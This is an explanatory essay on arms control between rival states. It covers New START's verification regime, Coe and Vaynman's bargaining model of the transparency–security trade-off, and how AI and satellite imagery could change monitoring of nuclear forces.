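# Which Security Arrangements AI Could Make Politically Feasible Between Rival States

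## What makes a security arrangement between rival states possible?

A security arrangement between rival states is an understanding by which governments that might fight each other try to make war less likely or cheaper to prepare for. Most such arrangements are arms control agreements, formal or informal, that limit weapons or military activity. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers capped the number of battleships each could keep. Later treaties limited American and Soviet, then Russian, nuclear missiles. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects what could replace it, because AI changes how much a state can learn about a rival's forces from outside, how much an inspector has to see, how well a state can defend itself, and which technologies are worth limiting.

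Restraint ought to appeal to both sides because nuclear forces are expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2025 Congressional Budget Office estimate that running and modernising the American force could cost more than $95 billion a year. States keep spending partly because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. For example, the United States builds missile interceptors to protect itself from attack, but Russia worries that they could one day stop a Russian retaliatory strike, and so weaken the threat that deters an American one. President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia's newest types of nuclear delivery vehicle are meant to counter American missile defences, so each government can honestly call its own programme defensive.

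A mutual limit would help only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes a dispute in which the difference mattered. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, and it required large early-warning radars to stand on a country's periphery and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over its interior. In the early 1980s the United States detected such a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Verifying the violation was harder than detecting the radar, because Soviet officials called it a space-tracking radar,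 which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site. The radar was useless for guiding interceptors, so the military stakes were small, but the Reagan administration pressed the case hard, at a time when its own new missile defence programme was being criticised as incompatible with the same treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

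Everyone agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about what it meant and how much it mattered, which is why Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, calls the final evaluation of compliance an essentially political process.

### Three tests

A security arrangement between rival states has to meet three conditions. The technical condition is that each side can tell whether the other is complying. The strategic condition is that each side is better off inside the deal than outside it. The third condition is political feasibility, which means that leaders can sign the deal, get it approved at home and keep it in force.

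The technical test does not require certainty. According to Woolf, American officials have traditionally called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Paul Nitze, a Reagan administration arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that one new treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". This standard makes sense when arsenals are large. Twenty hidden warheads would matter little between states that each have more than a thousand ready to fire, but a great deal between states that had agreed to keep fifty. Deep cuts therefore need much better verification than shallow ones.

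An agreement has to pass the strategic test for both parties, though they may want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, separates three motives: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage over a rival. Agreements that seek advantage are common but fragile. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own, and Japan later cheated. Other limits require no real sacrifice. Podvig and Woolf point out that several US-Soviet treaties mostly ratified decisions both sides would probably have taken anyway; by 1972, both had already concluded that missile defences were expensive and did not work well. Two treaties did force large changes, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the first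 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, but most experts think they resulted from the thaw between Washington and Moscow and did not cause it. This is a reason to be cautious about how much credit good verification deserves. It may have let willing governments go further than they otherwise could, but there is little sign that it made them willing.

Many agreements fail the political test after passing the other two well enough for negotiators to finish the text. Presidents signed SALT II in 1979 and START II in 1993, but neither came into force. The US Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds majority. Governments can also leave a treaty after approving it, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm peace research institute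 SIPRI, contrasts technical problems, which stay solved once they are solved, with political progress, which can reverse almost overnight.

### From satellites to inspectors

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first US-Soviet limits on nuclear arms in May 1972, in the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Moscow and Washington looked for limits they could check without entering each other's territory, so they relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. These promises mattered as much as the sensors because they made blinding a satellite or roofing over a missile field a violation in itself. Relying on satellites also shaped what the agreements limited, since satellites can count missile silos, which are large and fixed,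 but not the warheads inside them.

The INF Treaty went much further, abolishing all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is hard to check because a single hidden missile breaks it, so the two governments added data exchanges and on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility with the host's consent. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, described such inspections as a regular feature of arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, where the secrets and the stakes were greater. Baker finds the same pattern elsewhere, with every strong nuclear verification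 system growing out of a weaker one.

The INF Treaty ended despite good verification. Starting in 2013–14, the United States accused Russia of violating it with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Consultations failed to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew.

### New START

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It gave each country seven years to come down to three ceilings:

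- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, where "deployed" means, for a missile, sitting in or on its launcher
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

According to the official analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the treaty's last ceiling was meant to prevent "break out", in which a state keeps a reserve of empty launchers and quickly fills them once it decides to abandon the treaty. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead although a bomber can carry 16 to 20.

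Each side monitored the other by satellite. Twice a year each also declared its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base, and in between it notified the other of changes. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. Inspectors then checked a sample of the declarations, up to 18 times a year.

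Ten of those visits could be Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines or bombers. The host first declared how many re-entry vehicles sat on each deployed missile at the base. Each re-entry vehicle protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, so the number of vehicles equals the number of warheads. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles themselves. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, provided that the number remained visible. The other eight visits, Type Two inspections, went to sites that held only non-deployed systems. Inspectors there counted missiles, launchers and bombers, confirmed that the host had converted or destroyed the ones it claimed to have removed, and checked that closed facilities had stayed closed.

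Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a state secretly overloaded one missile in ten, ten random picks would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would drop to about 10 percent. So the inspections were a real deterrent to large-scale cheating but a weak one to marginal cheating, which is roughly what "effectively verifiable" means.

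For a decade the system ran smoothly. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, and the State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that the two had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications. They agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and inspections never restarted. In 2021 they extended the treaty to February 2026, using the one extension its text allowed. On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay under the three ceilings. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data in return.

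This left Washington with little beyond its own satellites and other intelligence. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. It could not certify compliance, because Russia had been close to the 1,550-warhead limit at its last declaration and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The department also conceded that inspections and fresh data would not have removed all doubt. By its assessment, satellites and other remote sources could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

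In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) writes that New START was a "hollow shell" by the time it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's ceilings for another year, but President Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. At a summit that November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders pledged dialogue but did not agree on limits.

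### Where AI enters

AI could change the terms of the three tests in four ways. The most direct is better monitoring from outside. The doubt over Russia's warheads in 2024 arose because satellites alone supplied too little information, and software that sifts far more imagery and sensor data than human analysts can read might reduce that doubt. Better monitoring would also affect inspections. According to *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand, 2013), a paper from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the better a state's own sensors are, the fewer and less intrusive its on-site inspections need to be. But no satellite photograph shows how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, so software would have to infer the number from indirect signs such as the movement of vehicles and crews. Software that locates a rival's mobile missiles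 in order to count them also provides the locations needed to attack them.

AI could make inspections more discreet. New START did this crudely by allowing covers over re-entry vehicles, which let inspectors count them but learn little else. An AI system might examine something far more sensitive, such as a warhead's internals or a site's records, and report only a verdict. Each side would then have to trust the system. Brotz and colleagues ran into this problem with much simpler electronic seals. If the host builds the equipment, the inspector has trouble trusting its readings, and if the inspector builds it, the host may never accept it near a nuclear weapon.

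Stronger defences would affect whether an arrangement passes the strategic test. A state risks less by holding back when attack is difficult and expensive, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* sets out the standard reasoning that states are then less likely to fight and less prone to the security dilemma. AI could have this effect if it made stopping drones, missiles or cyberattacks much cheaper. Nuclear weapons complicate this because states rely on the threat of retaliation to deter attack, so a defence good enough to stop retaliation is considered destabilising. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences for that reason.

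AI itself is also becoming something states might limit. Baker considers whether states could verify rules on training large models by checking the specialised chips that such training needs in very large numbers. One such rule would require training to stop once a model's hacking ability reaches a set level. Baker concludes that the difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that states had ways to inspect chips while protecting the owner's data and a modest first system to build on. Governments might balk at telling rivals where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles.

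## Why do rivals seldom limit their weapons even when both would gain?

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of the world's output, and agreements limited very little of it. Much of this spending cancels out. Rivals that both arm and end up with the same balance of power as before would have done better to agree on that balance and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explains too little, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect. They argue that a rival that inspects may also learn how to win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and use a mathematical model and several historical cases to argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

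### How the model works

The model is a bargaining game between two states with opposed interests. State B can arm, and in each period State A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step against B, which ends the game. That step could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up by A. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because each is costly and preserves A's power relative to B's, so "conflict" below includes an arms race.

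If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. B then decides whether to spend the period trying to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength as leverage. If it fails, B has to try again, and A may or may not detect the attempt.

Opening up raises the chance that A detects an attempt, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, for instance because inspectors recruit agents or identify targets. The conditions for a deal use the following symbols. The numbers in the last column are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

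| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what a payoff of 1 next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| T | Total value of the disputed issues over all periods, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| k | Cost to B of trying to arm for one period | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one period of trying succeeds | 0.1 |
| N | What B can expect from a conflict once it is newly armed | 9 |
| a, b | What A and B can expect if they make no deal | 6 and 3 |
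| τ | Chance that A, watching from outside, detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | 0.3 |
| τ′ | The same chance when B is open to monitoring | 0.6 |
| a′, b′ | What A and B can expect from a conflict that starts while B is open | 6.3 and 2.8 |

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, since success would force A to offer it more. In the example, B could expect about 3.74 from trying to arm period after period, and A will not accept less than the 6 it can get from a conflict now. Together they need 9.74, but only about 9.47 of the total would remain after B's spending on arms. Conflict therefore starts immediately, before B has armed. A gets 6, B gets 3, and the remaining 1 is wasted.

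### When a deal is possible

A deal would save the wasted amount, S = T − a − b, and A can use it to reward B for not arming. In a closed deal, A checks B's compliance only from outside. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − b) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. One attempt has a chance λ of raising B from b to N. B pays k now but would gain only next period, so the gain is discounted by δ. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating. A can offer B at most S on top of b, because A would do better without the deal if it offered more. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

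In the example, B's temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.1 × (9 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.44. With a detection chance of 0.3, B risks only 0.33, so it would cheat, and A knows this and makes no deal. With a detection chance of 0.5, B risks about 0.50 and the deal holds. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum detection chance, here about 0.43, the transparency requirement. It rises when B can arm quickly or the weapon would matter a great deal. It is also harder to meet when the weapon looks like something civilian, so they expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons.

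Suppose that A's detection chance from outside really is only 0.3. B could raise it to 0.6 by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn things that shift the conflict values to 6.3 for A and 2.8 for B. This open deal has to satisfy two conditions. The cheating condition ensures that B does not arm in secret while the inspectors are there:

δ[λ + τ′(1 − λ)]S′ ≥ δλ(N − b′) − k, where S′ = T − a′ − b′

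This is the closed-deal condition with the new values. (If openness gave A so little that it would rather return to having no deal than attack, the condition would still use a and b instead of a′ and b′.) The left side is now about 0.52 and the right side about 0.46, so the condition holds.

The walk-out condition ensures that neither side would do better by openly abandoning the deal. In a slightly simplified form, it is

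a′ + [λN + (1 − λ)b − k/δ] ≤ T

A could attack while B is still open and get a′. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, and the expression in brackets is its expected payoff from doing so. The deal must give each side at least as much as it would get by walking out, and the two shares can't add up to more than T. In the example, A needs 6.3 and B needs about 3.49, for a total of about 9.79, which is less than the 10 available. Inspections therefore make a deal possible where satellites and spies could not.

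The walk-out condition also limits how much inspections may help A. With these numbers, a′ cannot exceed about 6.51. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. An open deal is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to catch cheating but low enough to keep a′ within that limit.

Now suppose the inspectors make the same visits, but A analyses what they bring back with an AI system that infers much more from it, and a′ rises to 6.8. A would then need at least 6.8 from the deal to leave B alone. That leaves at most 3.2 for B, which could get 3.49 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so the deal fails. It would fail even if the AI system also made detection certain, because the walk-out condition does not depend on the chance of detection. If that chance stayed at 0.6, the deal would fail once a′ passed about 6.40, because the cheating condition would fail before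 the walk-out condition.

### What the trade-off explains

Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible. If A learned nothing from openness except whether B was arming, a′ and b′ would stay at 6 and 3, and any inspections that raised detection to 0.43 would be enough. B would have no reason to refuse them. Coe and Vaynman prove this in general and show that monitoring never has to be perfect. They conclude that a deal is possible even if the weapon would be decisive and A would be slow to respond to it, because perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off militarily than it would be without a deal.

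This result assumes that periods are short, so that B cannot get far in one before A reacts. With the invented numbers, if B's chance of arming in a single period rose to 0.19, a deal would fail even if A were certain to detect every attempt, because B would gain more from one quick attempt than A could take away afterwards. So openness may not be enough to make a deal work for weapons that a state could produce faster than its rival can notice and respond.

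The model is also simpler than real negotiations in other ways. It assumes that A never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because B might comply and be punished anyway. This would matter for any software that flags suspicious activity automatically. The model also assumes that both sides know all the values in it, whereas a real government has to guess what a rival could learn from an inspection. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect, and the main results still hold.

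The severity of the trade-off depends on what a deal limits and where the weapons are. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a nuclear explosion, means inspecting a few large reactors and enrichment plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs could mean inspecting many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as testing ordinary explosives. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Access to those bases would have given the United States targeting information. AI is one of the difficult cases because, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) observes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, its spread through civilian and military systems makes the two harder to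 separate.

The risk of admitting inspectors also depends on the type of state. A country with a free press and privately owned factories reveals less, because outsiders already know much about it. A government that hides corruption, weak units or disloyal officers has more to lose.

### Four historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the model on arms negotiations from three periods. For each, they ask whether outside monitoring was good enough and, if not, whether the participants thought inspections were safe.

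After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Outside monitoring was clearly inadequate, since Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and inspectors learned the extent of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. Meanwhile the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams.

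Nearly every inspection that Iraq obstructed was at a site of this kind, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and that the 2003 war would not have happened.

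The second test is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty considered inspections to count ships "clearly unnecessary", so the naval treaties included none. Armies and air forces were harder to watch. Conscription allowed a country to expand its army quickly, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers.

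France insisted on inspections for any deal on land or air forces, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how weak it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were so low that the risk was acceptable only while other countries did not know about the shortages. Ministers also feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about the Philippines' defences. Coe and Vaynman also found little evidence that governments had limited warships because they saw them as offensive weapons, because each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

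The Cold War evidence comes from pairs of similar negotiations in which one failed and the other succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately did not want them either, because Soviet inspectors checking re-entry vehicles might learn about American warhead design, but they thought they could not check a freeze without inspections. Eight years later SALT I succeeded without inspections, because satellites had become good enough to check limits on silos and submarines.

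The INF Treaty is an example of an open deal. The missiles it banned sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because they would expose American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

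Both sides found inspections safer in the second round, from 1985 to 1987. The main technical problem was that one Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could tell the two apart by measuring the second stage, without opening the missile's canister. Soviet leaders also reconsidered what they had to hide. When they discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leadership overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military without affecting the balance of power.

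### How much the cases prove

The cases are good evidence that governments worry about the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, because officials wrote about it in private. In 1951, for example, the CIA analysed whether the United States or the Soviet Union would learn more useful secrets from inspections. It recommended limiting inspections to protect American information, even though they were the only way to ensure Soviet compliance. Such internal documents are more reliable than public positions, because the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have refused itself, expecting the Soviet Union to reject them and look bad.

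It is much harder to show that the trade-off caused a negotiation to fail, because other things also changed between the failed and successful negotiations. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have locked in its numerical inferiority. By 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Similarly, Soviet leaders came to judge inspections less risky while Mikhail Gorbachev was changing much else about Soviet policy, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a milder trade-off from the effect of a leader who wanted a deal.

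Coe and Vaynman also say that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show that the trade-off caused all of that spending. The trade-off was only one of the obstacles in each setting, and Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety, not at random.

Iraq is the most disputed case. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter based largely on records that American-led forces captured in 2003, accepts that inspections threatened Saddam's rule, but mainly from 1998 onwards. It finds that the chief obstacle before then was that Iraqi leaders did not believe the United States would ever lift sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq had accepted long-term monitoring in 1993 and released large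 quantities of documents in 1995, but neither step ended the sanctions.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how Iraq could not get sanctions lifted while it denied its past programmes, but each admission made relief less likely. The leadership also had trouble controlling its own officials. If these accounts are right, safer inspections would have helped less than Coe and Vaynman suggest, because Iraq also doubted it would get anything in return.

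Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied inspections of Germany after the First World War as proof that intrusive monitoring of land and air forces could work. But Keiger (2006) compares those inspections with the ones in Iraq and finds that both governments managed to defy the inspectors, largely because the inspectors lacked intelligence of their own. Both inspection systems lasted barely seven years. If intrusive inspections of a hostile government do not reliably detect cheating, then rivals missed some arms control deals because monitoring could not reveal enough, and better protection of military secrets would not have made those deals possible.

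### Fear of cheating, domestic politics and the wish to win

The trade-off is one of several explanations for why arms control is rare. The most common is that governments fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman include this fear in their own explanation, arguing that inspections could remove it if governments could safely accept them. Past violations have also been less of a barrier than this fear would suggest. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was unresolved.

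Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it, so they have no common goal on which to base a treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, two states that want opposite things can still make a deal, because both save the cost of arming. Even a state that wants to expand should prefer to get what its strength would earn without paying for an arms race. That holds only if the state sees the race as a cost, and a government that expects its rival to go bankrupt first might welcome one.

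Some historians argue that American leaders resisted arms control because they thought nuclear superiority was valuable, or accepted it mainly for weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman again reply that even leaders who value superiority should want it at the lowest possible price, so this belief cannot by itself rule out every deal. They may be dismissing this explanation too quickly. *The Purposes of Arms Control* criticises work that insists on one logic of arms control and plays down other motives. Coe and Vaynman's model has this weakness, because the only reason either state has to sign is to save the costs of arming and conflict.

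Domestic politics is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Many scholars blame the failure of Cold War arms control on divisions within the United States, where hawks (those most suspicious of Moscow) opposed agreements that doves accepted. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two camps mostly disagreed about how likely and how serious Soviet cheating would be. If inspections had been safe, negotiators could have adopted enough monitoring to satisfy the most sceptical group.

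Better monitoring could plausibly win over hawks whose objections were really about verification, but some political opposition has nothing to do with verification. A State Department official later recalled that Congress would have attacked the Clinton administration in the 1990s for substantially easing sanctions on Iraq. Better monitoring would not have changed this refusal to reward compliance. Egel and Vaynman add that domestic groups may sink an agreement by demanding more transparency than it needs.

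### What new technology does to the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that three things should ease the trade-off: a trusted third party that carries out inspections and reports only whether a state is complying, better sensors that reduce the need for inspections, and more open societies. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that technology that provides more information does not always make agreements easier, because it may also make spying easier. She therefore asks three questions about any new technology.

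If a technology for unilateral monitoring lets a state see more from outside without the other side's consent, more agreements become possible without inspections. The model also implies that inspections would then reveal less new information, since inspectors who visit B's bases tell A less if satellites already show where the bases are. On the invented numbers, if outside surveillance had already moved the conflict values to 6.3 for A and 2.8 for B, the ceiling on what A may gain from inspections would rise from 6.51 to about 6.69, because B would gain less by shutting the inspectors out.

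Demonstrable control is the ability to show the monitored side what information a tool collects and that it collects nothing else. Vaynman uses the example of a human inspector. The host can decide where an inspector goes and for how long, and can confiscate the inspector's notes afterwards, but it cannot control where the inspector looks or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on its resolution and field of view. However, to prove the limits of an advanced tool, a state may have to reveal how it works, which may also be secret.

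Concealment is the monitored state's ability to hide things. If a technology helps a state hide violations, its rival will demand more intrusive inspections, but if it helps the state hide unrelated secrets, inspections become safer for that state. Vaynman suspects that most innovations will do both. She assesses four technologies below.

| Technology | Monitoring from outside | Demonstrable control | Hiding violations | Effect on agreements |
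|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better and cheaper | Mostly irrelevant, since they need no access | Harder if coverage is constant, but easier for a state that knows what satellites can see | More likely |
| Drones | Better, but states may shoot them down | Low, because a drone can easily change its path | Similar to satellites | More likely if used from outside, less likely as part of inspections |
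| 3D printing | Mixed | High, because digital build files show what a state is making | Easier, because production is small and flexible | Mixed |
| AI | Faster analysis of more data, but with unpredictable failures | Very low | Easier, through fake images and tricks that fool software | Less likely |

Vaynman accepts that software for sorting satellite images would make agreements without inspections easier to reach, but she is pessimistic about AI, mostly because of its effect on inspections. A host would not know what a rival's AI could infer by combining an apparently harmless detail with other intelligence. The rival would be reluctant to explain a system that might have other military uses, and it could not fully explain a neural network even if it wanted to. This is the case in which a′ rises to 6.8 while the visits stay the same, except that B does not know the value of a′ and may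 assume the worst.

Vaynman wrote about AI before today's models existed. She describes image classifiers that can mistake a sloth for a racing car after small changes to the picture, and she worries that stickers could make a tank look like a delivery truck. Current systems are far more capable, so her arguments about reliability are now weaker. Her argument about inspections has held up better because it never depended on AI being unreliable. A more capable system can infer more from the same visit, so the host has more to fear from it. Her overall conclusion is still a judgement about how several effects add up, and she had no AI-assisted treaty to test it against.

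AI's effect also depends on how a state uses it. Using AI to analyze satellite images mainly raises τ, the chance of detecting cheating from outside, and so helps closed deals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an intermediate arrangement in which remote sensing replaces on-site visits. Using AI to analyze what inspectors bring home raises a′ and can make an open deal fail when it would otherwise have worked.

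Vaynman suggests that rivals could build specialised AI monitoring tools together from the beginning, so that each side understood the tools' limits. Otherwise, states may prefer cameras and human observers, because everyone knows roughly what those can collect. Even the simple scanner used under the INF Treaty took a lot of explaining. American experts had to take Soviet experts through its technical details before the treaty, and Soviet officials later complained that it was capturing images several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

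## Can AI let states check a limit without entering a rival's territory?

As long as Russia refuses to restart New START's inspections, any new limit has to rest on what each side can learn from outside the other's territory. The most detailed plan for such a limit is *Inspections Without Inspectors*, which the physicist Igor Morić and the nuclear analyst Matt Korda published with FAS in November 2025, three months before the treaty expired. Under their plan, the two governments would keep the treaty's ceilings on launchers and warheads but drop the inspections. They would resume exchanging data and notifications, renew their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and help each other get the pictures they need.

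Morić and Korda call this help "cooperative technical means". National technical means only require a state to leave its rival's sensors alone, but cooperative technical means require it to act, for example by opening a silo door while a satellite passes over. The host keeps control of what else the satellite can photograph, and no foreigners enter the base. The plan therefore can't check some things that inspectors could, but it avoids most of the danger of letting them in.

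SALT II is a rough precedent. The US Senate never approved it, yet both sides observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. Morić and Korda would accept a similarly informal deal, which states could join or leave without a ratification vote.

### Counting launchers

Silos are the easiest launchers to count because their construction is hard to hide. The hole for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres wide, and digging it produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, several teams of private analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months.

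Bombers, submarines and mobile launchers move, so Morić and Korda would start by watching the few plants that build them, whose locations are widely known. Satellites would then count them at their bases. Each mobile launcher would carry a painted code, or at least a mark identifying its home base, and its crew would leave it in the open at agreed times or when the other side asked. Crews could cover the marks before going on patrol. Bombers would carry codes on the wings or fuselage, large enough to read from space. Before a submarine left an underground base, its navy would have to announce the departure and expose the boat to satellites.

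A count like this would have gaps, but so did New START's count of mobile launchers. After the United States announced an inspection, Russia had an hour to lock down the base, and American inspectors saw that this was often enough time to drive launchers out first.

### Looking inside

New START limited deployed missiles separately from launchers, so each side also had to know whether the other's launchers were loaded. Under the plan, the inspecting state would choose a silo or a submarine in port and name a time window, and the host would open the door or hatch. The host could cover any parts inside that the agreement did not limit.

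How much this would show depends on the image's resolution, roughly the size of the smallest detail it captures. The best ordinary commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. In one such image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps in the tubes were loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. Government satellites take sharper images. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian launch, and amateur analysts worked out that an American spy satellite had probably taken it, at a resolution of 10 centimetres or better. Morić and Korda think images this sharp could show whether a silo is loaded if the weather is good and the host cooperates, for example by painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour, lighting the silo or placing a radar reflector in an empty one.

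| Task | Resolution needed | Commercial satellites in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the vehicles and equipment that load a silo | 2.5–4.5 m | Sharp enough |
| Notice an open silo door | 1.2–2.5 m | Sharp enough |
| Tell types of aircraft apart | 1 m | Sharp enough |
| Tell types of vehicle apart | 0.3 m | Just sharp enough |
| Spot the fins that mark a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber | Finer than 0.3 m | Not reliably |
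| Tell whether an open silo holds a missile | About 0.1 m | Doubtful |
| Measure or count nuclear weapon components | 0.03 m | Not sharp enough |

Several of these figures are rough guides because they come from a 1996 US government brief that drew on still older data. They suggest a qualification to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021), which judged that sharper images no longer mattered much and that the important change was more frequent satellite passes. That is right for noticing activity around a silo but wrong for looking inside one.

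Satellites need to pass frequently because their orbits are predictable, and a state could load a missile while none was overhead. Sandia estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 missile would take about 12 hours, with cranes and support vehicles on site throughout. A satellite that passes more than once every 12 hours should catch part of the operation. The host could still claim the work was maintenance, so the other side would have to notice that maintenance at that base seemed unusually frequent.

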